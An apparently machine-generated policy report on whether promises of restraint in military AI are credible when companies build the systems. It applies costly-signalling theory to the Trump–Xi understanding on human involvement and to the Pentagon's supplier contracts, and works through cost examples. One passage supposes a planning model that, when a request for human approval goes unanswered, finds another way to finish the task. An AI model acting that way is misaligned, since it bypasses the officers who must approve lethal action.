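# Promises about military AI: how credible they are when companies act independently of their governments

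## Why promises about military AI depend on companies

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise require human judgement, such as reading drone footage, planning supply routes or picking out targets. Dozens of governments have promised to use it with restraint. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action" on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI. China abstained, although it had endorsed the declaration from the first summit in the series, held in The Hague a year earlier. Only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed a later agreement in the series.

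Governments make all of these promises, but private companies build most of the systems involved, and companies answer to investors, customers and staff as well as to the state. Such a promise is a *public-private commitment*, meaning that keeping it depends on both a government and the companies that build or supply the technology. A rival government deciding whether to believe the promise has to consider both, while the older theory of promises between states dealt mostly with governments alone.

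### What makes a promise believable

A *commitment* is a promise to do, or not to do, something in the future, as when a defence ministry announces that it will keep AI out of the command of its nuclear weapons. The commitment is *credible* if a rival expects the ministry to keep it and so, for example, sees no need to put its own missiles on higher alert. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the terms in much the same way in its study of how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It adds a stricter test from game theory, under which a rival should believe a promise only if keeping it will still be rational when the time comes, however sincere the promise was when it was made.

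Dishonest governments make promises too. Quek explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) that nobody can credibly reveal a private intention when listeners know the speaker has a reason to bluff. An army will describe its new drones as defensive whether or not it plans a surprise attack. That description is *cheap talk*, a statement the speaker can make and later contradict without losing anything.

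The best-known remedy is a *costly signal*, a statement or act that reveals intent because the sender loses something by making it or by going back on it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) uses the standard military example, mobilising troops. A government that moves an army to the border in a crisis spends money that a government unwilling to fight would rather save. The paper's other example is a public pledge that voters at home would punish a leader for breaking. Later writers have divided such costs into four kinds.

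Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal can be credible even if an honest sender loses nothing by sending it, as long as a dishonest sender would lose too much by copying it. Suppose a country invites foreign inspectors to an airbase to confirm that no aircraft there can fire without a human order. If none can, the country gives up only a few hours and perhaps a few secrets, but the visit would be disastrous if the base had many aircraft that could. The invitation is informative because a country with something to hide would seldom send it.

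Talk alone can still be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can build arms, find new allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. In that setting, even statements that carry no direct penalty can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions, because hostile words may provoke reactions the speaker would rather avoid. A friendly statement about military AI may therefore carry some weight by itself, but it is unclear how much, because a government with bad intentions has good reason to make the same statement.

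Governments still have to interpret any signal they receive. Jervis wrote in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that to decide how to act, a government must predict how others will act, which requires an image of their intentions. That image may be wrong. *Misperception* is a false belief that one government holds about another's intentions or capabilities, as when a general staff takes a neighbour's test of automated missile defences for preparation to strike first. It can lead a government to doubt an honest promise or believe a dishonest one.

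### Reassuring is harder than threatening

Nearly all promises of restraint in military AI are attempts at *reassurance*, which means convincing a rival that one will not attack or exploit it. A navy might pledge, for example, that its unmanned boats will never fire first. A threat, such as a warning that the navy will fire on any ship that crosses a line, is meant to convince others that it is willing to fight. Threats and reassurances often come together. Yoder repeats an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, "stop or I'll shoot." The threat works only if the other person trusts that stopping will prevent the shot.

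Yoder argues that reassuring others is systematically harder than making credible threats, for reasons that bear closely on AI. One reason is that power changes. A rising state has a motive to behave well while others can still hurt it, so its good conduct now is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Threats do not have this problem, because a state that is gaining power will, if anything, become more willing to fight. Patell and Guest find this problem acute with AI. A large enough lead in AI might one day make the penalties that restrain the United States today seem trivial, and a rival can foresee this.

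Many gestures of restraint that would show a state's peaceful intent also make it easier to attack. Even a peaceful state therefore hesitates to make them, and its rival cannot tell this caution from ill will. A government that would welcome a world without autonomous weapons may still refuse to give up its own while it is unsure whether it can trust its neighbour.

Motives are also hard to judge. Yoder considers states with several disputes at once, where a rival's concession on an issue it barely cares about can be mistaken for general goodwill. Companies add to the uncertainty. When an AI developer turns down military work, observers abroad have to work out whether the refusal reflects national restraint, fear of a staff revolt or a disagreement over price. Yoder doesn't rule out reassurance, but argues that it faces obstacles that threats do not. A promise of restraint in military AI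 therefore starts from a weaker position than a threat, even without the uncertainty about what companies will do.

### Why AI is not like a missile

Private companies have long made military equipment, and Patell and Guest mention that contractors make many of the American military's systems. But a contractor builds a missile to a military's order and has hardly anyone else to sell it to. Older automated weapons also had narrow purposes. The Phalanx gun, for instance, is designed to shoot down missiles that get close to a ship. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contrasts such bounded systems with modern AI, which armed forces are bringing into a much wider range of operations.

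The change came with foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that companies train on vast amounts of data and customers then adapt. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a Harvard study group, lists military uses that include war-gaming, forecasting repairs and planning logistics. It names as examples Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which are better known for helping people write letters and computer code.

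AI's generality makes promises about its military use hard to judge. An inspector can count missile silos, but could walk through a data centre without learning whether the machines were sorting invoices or military targets. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage describes this as a basic obstacle, because the same system can serve harmless or harmful ends, and revealing which it serves may compromise security, privacy or trade secrets. Brundage thinks the obstacle can be overcome, and points to nuclear arms control, where rivals learned to inspect one another's weapon sites.

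Military and civilian customers also draw on the same computing power, so a company's decision about whom to sell to can affect what the government can do. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Officials seem to have feared misuse, but they also doubted that the company had enough computing power to take on more customers and still serve the government.

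The companies also know more about the technology than governments do. Mishra and colleagues describe a private sector with significant advantages over the public sector at every stage of production, from designing chips to training the most advanced models. They conclude that national security increasingly depends on these firms' business decisions and ethical standards. Those standards can change, as they did when Google, Meta and OpenAI dropped their initial bans on military use of their models. A government that promises its AI will behave in a certain way is relying on a supplier to know how the model behaves and to keep providing it.

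How much a government depends on companies varies with the country and the system. Much military AI is specialised software rather than an adapted chatbot. For example, Project Maven, the Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used image recognition to find objects in surveillance data, though companies built that too, first Google and then Palantir. Governments also have power over their suppliers, as the request about Mythos shows. Mishra and colleagues observe that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, so needing a company's consent may be much less of an obstacle in China than in the United States.

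### The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025

Contracts announced in 2025 give one indication of how much the United States depends on companies for military AI. On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The four companies were to help develop "agentic" workflows for various missions, in which AI carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision. Officials described the companies as leaders in developing the most advanced models, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the contracts were also meant to narrow the gap in knowledge between the Defense Department and the private sector, so officials in effect acknowledged that the gap existed.

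OpenAI's award had already come in June, and the Pentagon will spend the full $800 million only if it takes up all its options on the four contracts, as Breaking Defense (2025) explained. Even the full amount would be minor as spending, at about 0.1 per cent of an annual defence budget of more than $800 billion.

The awards are better evidence of who had the technology. The Pentagon became one customer among many for firms that were already selling to others and continued to do so. On the day of the awards, xAI put its products on sale to every federal department and agency, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

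The Pentagon had also signed with four suppliers at once. This limits the power of any one of them, since a government has little need for a company's consent if it can replace that company when it refuses. Whether the Pentagon could actually replace a supplier became a practical question within a year, when it fell out with Anthropic over the military uses of Claude.

### The claim that joint promises are stronger

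A promise that depends on both a government and its suppliers should presumably be more believable when both make it. The fullest statement of this idea is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They write that commitments about AI can become more credible when government and company leaders send compatible messages. They also warn that a company's interests may diverge from those of the state where it is headquartered, and that officials may misread signals if they lack the context to assess capabilities in different areas of technology.

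CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* draws on three case studies: how major powers signal their intentions on military AI and autonomous weapons, the American government's advocacy of "democratic AI" (AI that respects human rights and privacy), and companies' conduct in releasing large language models. It lists policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models among the ways a government can stake its reputation. It concludes from the three cases together that some signals are unintended, that companies may weigh costs differently from governments, and that pairing public and private messages and actions can be a powerful source of costly signals. The actions matter because matching statements alone may not be credible.

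In 2023 it made sense to study major powers' signals about weapons and companies' signals about language models as separate cases. Less than two years later, the Pentagon was buying language models. The claim about joint messages now has to hold for military use of language models, and evidence from either case alone will not establish that it does.

If a government promises that no AI system will select a human target without an officer's approval, and a supplier publishes the same rule, the supplier's agreement adds information only if the company could have refused and survived. The divergence of interests that Imbrie, Daniels and Toner list as a danger therefore also makes a company's agreement informative.

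The rival government must also recognize that the company is independent of the state, and it may not. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments may believe American companies and the American state are closely linked even where the links are few. The US Army could encourage that belief by bringing senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir into a new unit, Detachment 201. A rival that sees company and state as a single actor will treat the supplier's rule as a repeat of the government's own promise.

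An official in the rival capital who has to decide whether to believe the promise about human targets therefore needs to know exactly what the government promised, who could break the promise, and what they would lose by breaking it. The official also needs to know how well AI companies have kept their own promises, whether the supplier's agreement makes the government any easier to believe, and what happens if the supplier refuses to go along with the government. It is just as important to know how colleagues at home interpret foreign companies' actions, and how far those companies' exaggerations about their own models mislead them. The last question is a practical one about how the government and the supplier could make their joint promise stronger.

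## What exactly is promised, and who could break it

To decide whether to believe a promise, an official needs a full written statement of who is making it, what act it rules out, under what conditions, for how long, and how anyone would find out about a breach. Public promises about military AI rarely cover all five points. For example, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but it covers hardly any of the five.

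### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the understanding to CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he restated the promise as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

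These three sentences rule out different things. Suppose an admiral orders 500 drones to attack a port, and the drones then pick their own targets for six hours. The admiral has kept the promise in the last sentence, since a human launched the operation, but has broken the one in the first, because software made hundreds of decisions with nobody involved. Whether the admiral has broken the middle one depends on whether the "action" is the whole attack or the destruction of a single radar station. The last promise is also very easy to keep and gives up almost nothing, because presidents and generals have little wish to let software start their wars.

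The Chinese account is different. In Xinhua's official readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout doesn't mention armed forces when it discusses AI. It presents the line as Xi's own proposal rather than an agreement, although it does record an agreement on an "action plan" for relations between the two countries. Xi had already called for human control of AI at the White House two months earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

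Beijing's readout omitted the agreement Bessent described, but it also omitted the trade truce between the two countries, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and nobody doubts that the truce exists. The omission therefore doesn't show that Bessent made the agreement up. Outsiders can't tell whether Chinese officials left out a real understanding because they didn't want others to hold them to it, or Bessent mistook a general remark about human control for an agreement about weapons.

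Trump's own words suggest that the agreement is unfinished. At a press conference on 20 November, he said the two leaders were "going to do some joint guardrails". The White House published a fact sheet on the trip that day, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), updated a day later, reported that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, reported that the White House had not answered a request for comment on the agreement.

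The leaders issued one written text in Shenzhen, together with Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives it in full, and the White House released its own copy. The declaration's four points deal with United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, and none concerns AI. Press accounts of the military promise therefore rest on Bessent's interview.

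### The promise in five parts

Writing the promise out from Bessent's account shows how much an official would have to guess.

| Part | What Bessent's account contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Trump and Xi, or "both sides" | Whether the promise covers suppliers, allies and later presidents |
| Forbidden act | Military decisions, major actions or the launch of major operations by SI with no human involved | What "involved", "major" and "SI" mean |
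| Conditions | None | Whether it applies to cyberattacks, self-defence or a war already under way |
| Duration | None | Whether it outlasts either leader |
| Means of checking | None | What either side could inspect, and what would count as proof |

"Involved" is the most important of the undefined words. It might mean that an officer approves each target, that an officer watches and can call off an attack, or only that an officer switched the system on. Both governments' official language already allows a loose reading. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require anyone to approve each shot. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on such weapons, China applied the label "unacceptable" only to systems that have all of several features, including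 that no human intervenes at any point in the task and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside that definition. If each government reads "involved" in its own way, both could keep the promise while using drones that select and kill people without human approval of each target.

"Major" could refer to the number of troops, the number of deaths or the danger of a wider war, and these measures often diverge. Firing a single torpedo at an aircraft carrier involves few troops but could greatly increase the danger of a wider war. A cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity may involve no troops. Trump uses "SI" to mean AI in general, but it is unclear whether the term includes older automated weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which can fire without an order for each shot.

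The promise also has no stated end, though an understanding between two presidents can lapse when one of them leaves office or changes his mind. Legislation would be more durable, but Congress has not passed either of the two bills that Frudd mentions. Senator Mark Kelly introduced both, including the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American military.

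Checking compliance is harder still, because the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that does not may be a single software setting, which no satellite can photograph. Inspectors could not tell from the wreckage after a strike whether an officer had approved the target. The attacking side would have records, but it would have strong reason to show only those that helped its case.

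### Two earlier agreements and a new command

In November 2024, Xi had made a narrower promise with Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden. Both men endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point. The published statements alone make this promise more credible than the Shenzhen understanding, since each government could quote the other's words against it.

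The forbidden act is clearer too. Everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is, and any use of one would be a major event. Companies also matter less, because governments hold the weapons and presidents reserve the decision to use them. But the promise is still somewhat vague. A president who has six minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles is in control only formally. The statement included no way to check compliance, and Asia Financial reported at the time that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague for anyone to break.

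The second agreement came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House's fact sheet of 26 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a regular US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of SI, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

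This was a promise to do something, and such promises can be easier to check. If an American officer rings during an incident and nobody in Beijing picks up, the American side knows at once. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report from Greece, notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what information the two sides would share. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times before the announcement that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it.

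The promise would also depend on companies. If an AI agent run by an American firm broke into a Chinese power company's network, the firm would probably know before the White House did. American officials could report only what the firm had told them, and the published terms don't require firms to tell them anything.

Trump said the September agreement did not include a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 30 September, days after the two governments announced the channel and seven weeks before Shenzhen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled Secretary of War) announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is meant to expand the American military's AI and drone capabilities, Frudd reports.

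The new command is compatible with the later Shenzhen understanding, since a force of autonomous drones could respect it if officers approved the major attacks. But the command makes the missing definitions urgent. A staff officer writing its rules would need to know whether a swarm may choose targets within an area that a human has approved, which is unclear from Bessent's account. Analysts in Beijing who want to know what Americans mean by "involved" will learn more from those rules than from the interview.

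### Who could break the promise in the United States

Two presidents made the promise, but other people will write the software and operate it. Before anyone uses a system that recommends targets for air strikes, several groups handle it, and each could break the promise in a different way.

The *model developer* trains the underlying AI. In the United States this might be any of the four companies that won Pentagon awards in July 2025. A developer can't order an air strike, but it shapes what the model does in situations its instructions don't cover. An update might make a planning model more persistent, so that when a request for approval goes unanswered, it looks for another way to finish the task. The developer may have meant only to please business customers. The Pentagon might not discover the change until the model had acted on it.

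The *cloud host* owns the data centres where the model runs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a large Pentagon cloud contract since 2022. Hosts often cannot see what a military customer is doing, especially on classified networks, but they can withdraw their services. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after press reports that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A host is therefore better placed to interrupt a breach than to cause one, but it may rely on journalists to learn that a breach is happening.

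A *defence integrator*, such as Palantir in the case of Project Maven, builds the model into a military system. Integrators attract less public attention than the developers of famous chatbots, but they may have more influence over whether a human is really involved, because they design the screen on which an officer approves a strike. The system could wait for the officer to press a button, or it could go ahead with the strike unless the officer objects within 30 seconds. A government could truthfully describe both designs as complying with the promise, since both have a human in the process, but the second would allow a strike even if the officer was away from the screen.

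A *military unit* can break the promise even when its software complies with it. An officer who receives 200 recommendations an hour may approve them all without reading them. A commander under attack may switch a defensive system to automatic and leave it there.

Finally, *users of open weights* could break the promise. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot monitor those copies or shut them off. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used Llama, Meta's open model, to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them in a Chinese laboratory. An allied army or a militia that neither the American nor the Chinese president commands could do the same with either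 country's models.

### Who could break it in China

China has the same layers, but different organisations fill them, and outsiders know less about how they work together. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, is the developer that appears most often in discussions of the Chinese army. In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that procurement records of the army and its suppliers referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times, and that the company had provided services to military research institutions. Reuters could not verify the figure. Its own review, published that October, found a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. It also described a vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that used DeepSeek's AI and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself.

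These records are good evidence that army buyers want DeepSeek's models, but much weaker evidence about the company itself. A tender is a request, and the public record may never show whether a supplier fulfilled it. Because the weights are public, an army unit or an integrator such as Norinco can also install the model without asking or telling DeepSeek. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that banned military use. Its next major model, R1, came out a month later under a standard open-source licence with no such ban, so an army engineer who runs R1 is not breaking any promise made to or by DeepSeek.

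Chinese cloud companies have military links too, according to the Pentagon, which lists Alibaba and Tencent among firms with ties to the Chinese armed forces (Ordoñez and Myre, 2026, *The latest from Trump's press conference*). Both were among the buyers when the Trump administration approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced American chips to Chinese companies. Some of those chips may not have arrived, and Bessent told CNBC that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 had been scarce. Still, Washington has approved chips for firms that it suspects of helping the other party to the promise. Chinese customers also rent computing power in overseas data centres, so a Chinese system might run on a foreign host's machines. Washington has tightened its rules on those centres.

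American officials sometimes treat all these companies as arms of the state, on the grounds of *military-civil fusion*. Xi has promoted this national strategy since the mid-2010s to move technology, money and people between China's civilian economy and its armed forces. It works largely through incentives, such as investment funds and easier access to defence contracts, and does not by itself oblige a robot maker or an AI laboratory to bid for army work. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that outsiders often mistake the strategy's ambitions for achievements.

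Other rules, such as the intelligence law of 2017, require Chinese companies to cooperate with state security bodies. A mobilisation law of 2010 also lets the state requisition civilian resources in an emergency. A Chinese company can therefore stay out of military business in ordinary times, but it has little legal protection if the state insists. Chinese suppliers are unlikely to resist if Xi wants them to build in human approval, which should reassure an American official judging the Shenzhen promise, but they are just as unlikely to resist if he later wants it removed.

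In these conditions, a company's own promise may not keep an army from arming its robots. In October 2022, the robot maker Unitree and five other companies, led by the American firm Boston Dynamics, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review, "when possible", what customers intended to do with the robots. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. Reuters later reported, citing images in state media, that China's army had used armed Unitree robots in drills. Unitree did not answer Reuters's questions.

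The images do not prove that Unitree broke its pledge, because its robots are commercial products and the army could have bought some through a dealer and mounted the rifles itself. But the pledge failed to keep the robots unarmed. It bound six manufacturers but none of their customers, including the army, which had made no such pledge.

### Four combinations of state and company

The table below sorts promises by who has made them. A promise with the same wording may belong in different rows for different countries, or change rows when a supplier changes its terms. A promise by the state alone is least worrying where the state controls the whole process, as with the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is much less reliable for the systems Bessent was talking about, because the companies that design them have not agreed to anything.

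A company's position can contradict its government's by being stricter or looser. The company may prohibit something its government wants to do, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude. Or a government may promise that officers will approve every strike while its integrator advertises drones that need no approval. A rival will probably find the second case more alarming, because the product for sale is better evidence than the promise.

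| Who has promised | Example | Who could still break the promise | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and company | Hypothetical: a government promises that officers will approve every human target, and its developer, host and integrator put the same rule in their contracts | Military units; users of open weights; any party that drops the rule | A good deal, if the companies could have refused |
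| State only | The Biden–Xi statement; the Trump–Xi understanding as Bessent described it | Military units; suppliers whose designs make approval a formality | What the leaders say they intend, but little about their suppliers |
| Company only | The robot makers' pledge of 2022 | Any customer, including the company's own army | What the company says it wants, and nothing about the state |
| State and company contradict each other | The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon | The government, by finding another supplier; the company, by changing its terms | That the two disagree, but not which will prevail |

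## What it would cost to break the promise

Leaders and companies keep many promises they would rather break because breaking them would cost too much. An official judging another country's promise about military AI therefore has to estimate that cost, which could include lost votes, allies, money or a supplier's services. But even a large cost gives a government no reason to keep its promise if it would bear that cost either way.

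### Four kinds of cost

Fearon distinguished two ways to make a statement costly. *Tying hands* means arranging to suffer later if one breaks one's word, usually through an *audience cost*, the political or reputational damage a leader or company suffers for doing so publicly. Reiter (2025) recounts in *Introduction* that Thomas Schelling developed the idea in the 1950s, when the United States needed to convince others that it would go to war over distant interests. *Sinking costs* means spending something now that one can't recover.

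Kai Quek noticed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that tied-hands and sunk costs differ both in when they fall and in whether they depend on the sender's conduct. Tied-hands costs fall later and only on a sender who breaks the promise, while sunk costs fall immediately on everyone who sends the signal. The other two combinations are *instalment costs*, which fall later regardless of conduct, like the upkeep of a military base abroad, and *reducible costs*, which fall immediately but which the sender can recover by doing what it said it would. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States evacuated military families from its base at Guantánamo. This was a nuisance, but it would have made a war less costly, so it made the threat of war more believable. Patell and Guest reverse the idea for promises of restraint, so that the sender recovers the cost by staying peaceful.

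The examples below are invented, though several adapt suggestions from CSET. One example involves a *usage policy*, a developer's written rules on what customers may do with its AI models.

| Kind of cost | When it falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Government example | Company example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a promise-breaker pays | A president announces on television that officers will approve every strike on people | A developer puts the same rule in its usage policy, and will lose staff and customers if it drops the rule |
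| Sunk | Now | No | A ministry builds a range to test whether drones obey orders to stop | A developer pays for months of tests for military misuse before releasing a model |
| Instalment | Later | No | A ministry signs a ten-year contract, which it cannot cancel, for outside monitoring of its AI chips | A developer owes an auditor a yearly fee, even if it ends the audits |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, a promise-keeper gets it back | A government places AI chips in a neutral country that may destroy them after a breach | A defence integrator deposits money that it recovers after five years without a breach |

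A single measure often supports a promise in more than one way. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) showed that mobilising troops costs money at once and also ties a government's hands, because it improves the army's chances if war comes. Similarly, a ministry that rebuilds its drones so that none can fire without a signal from an officer pays for the work now, and would have to pay again, and wait, to remove the feature.

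How much a rule constrains a government depends on who can change it. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, as it did in January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, described that revision as the first major update since 2012. Changing a law would require a vote in Congress. ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force. It argues mainly from operational risk, but such a law would also make a president's promise harder to break.

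Audiences must also know what the rule is. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that Pentagon officials, think-tank experts and world leaders often cite a requirement for a human "in the loop" that the directive does not contain. Foreign critics could therefore accuse the United States of breaking a promise it never made.

Quek tested how convincing people find the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. Tied hands and instalment costs showed a similar pattern, in which a signal with a cost of 2 was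 no more convincing than one with a cost of 0. Only reducible costs made the threat more convincing at 2, raising the average rating from 3.11 to 4.04, and then to 4.95 at 10.

These results suggest that a token gesture, such as a small grant for drone safety research, may achieve nothing. But the participants were not officials, and they judged threats rather than promises of restraint. Ratings of the threat that carried no cost also ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, although they should have been similar. The wording evidently mattered about as much as the costs, so the experiments are a poor guide to which kind of cost works best.

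### When a promise holds

Suppose a government would gain *G* by breaking a promise but would also incur a cost *C*. Breaking the promise leaves it with *G* − *C* and keeping it leaves it with 0, so it will keep the promise if *C* is greater than *G*. Patell and Guest derive essentially the same condition from a game between two states. A large enough cost will restrain even an aggressive government, so its rival doesn't need to find out whether it is well-meaning.

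If the government has also spent *S* on a testing range, breaking the promise leaves it with *G* − *C* − *S*, and keeping it leaves it with −*S*. It has spent *S* in both cases, so *S* cancels out and the comparison is still between *G* and *C*. Instalments also cancel out if the government has to pay them whatever it does. But a deposit that it recovers only by keeping its word adds to *C*.

*Substitutability* is how easily a government can replace a company that refuses with one that does not, and it can decide whether the government keeps its promise. Suppose a government has promised that an officer will approve every strike on a person, and its AI supplier has made the same rule a condition of service. In a war, letting drones choose their own targets would be worth 10 to the government. Breaking the promise would bring an audience cost of 4 and the loss of the supplier, which is worth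 8.

| Available substitutes | Audience cost | Loss from supplier's withdrawal | Total cost | Gain from breaking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 12 | 10 | The promise holds |
| Replace a quarter of the loss | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 | Exact balance |
| Replace three quarters of the loss | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 | The promise fails |

The promise fails once other suppliers can replace more than a quarter of the loss, even if the government is just as sincere and the first supplier as determined as before. An expensive testing range would not prevent this. If the government had spent 20 on one and substitutes covered three quarters of the loss, it would end up at −16 by breaking the promise and −20 by keeping it.

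A rival can only guess at these numbers and at whether the supplier would leave. If a supplier with no substitute had only an even chance of leaving, the expected loss would be 4 rather than 8, and the total cost of 8 would be too low to deter a breach. Secrecy also lowers the expected cost, because voters and suppliers can't punish a breach they never hear about. But the promise may be more credible in a short war. A ministry that could replace its supplier within a year might be unable to do so during a three-week war, when it would be most tempted to let the drones choose.

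### Whether the public punishes broken promises of restraint

The audience cost of 4 in the example may be too high. The concept of audience costs fits threats well. If a president warns that the navy will fire on any ship that crosses a line, and then lets one cross, the president looks weak or incompetent. A president who means the threat loses nothing by making it as publicly as possible, so a cautious, half-hearted threat suggests a bluff.

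Governments rarely have a safe way to prove that their promises of restraint are sincere. Yoder argues that the most convincing gestures often leave a country easier to attack, so even honest governments may offer only half-measures, which dishonest ones can easily copy. Voters may not hold a government to its promise, since many value toughness. A president who promised that officers would approve every strike, and then dropped the rule to win a battle, might even become more popular.

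Promises of restraint also usually have to last longer than threats made in a crisis. Yoder cites Fearon's view that tied hands work less well over long periods, because leaders and circumstances change and the penalty for breaking a commitment falls less directly on the leader who made it. Allies could punish a broken promise instead, but only if they disliked the change of policy and could distance themselves from the country that made it without too much harm to their own interests.

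Survey experiments support the claim about threats. *Is There a Trump Effect*, based on an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for making threats and backing down. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) studied how people abroad perceive such punishment. They told some of their 1,404 American participants about a foreign leader who threatened to remove an American base by force and then did nothing. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than for a leader who had made no threat. The drop was about the same for dictators as for elected leaders, so Americans may believe that Xi, too, would lose approval at home for backing down.

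The evidence on broken promises of peace is weaker. Jack Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, but a later attempt to replicate the result failed. Yoder reports that experiments have found weaker audience costs for assurances than for threats, or none at all.

Foreign audiences may be less forgiving. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment from May 2024 in which 1,515 American adults read that China or Japan would announce a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment to peace. In that half, the share who thought they would believe China's future commitments was 18 percentage points lower. For Japan, an American ally, the difference was only 5 points and could have been due to chance.

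The experiment found that a country can lose credibility abroad by breaking its word, which Patell and Guest take as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. But the experiment did not test whether the country's own voters would punish their leaders, or whether the prospect of losing credibility makes a promise more believable. Participants were also not significantly less willing to work with either government, so a damaged reputation may have little practical effect.

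If the audience cost in the worked example were 1 rather than 4, the total cost would be 9 even with no substitute supplier, which is slightly too low for the promise to hold. The supplier would be providing nearly all of the restraint.

### If AI gives one country an overwhelming lead

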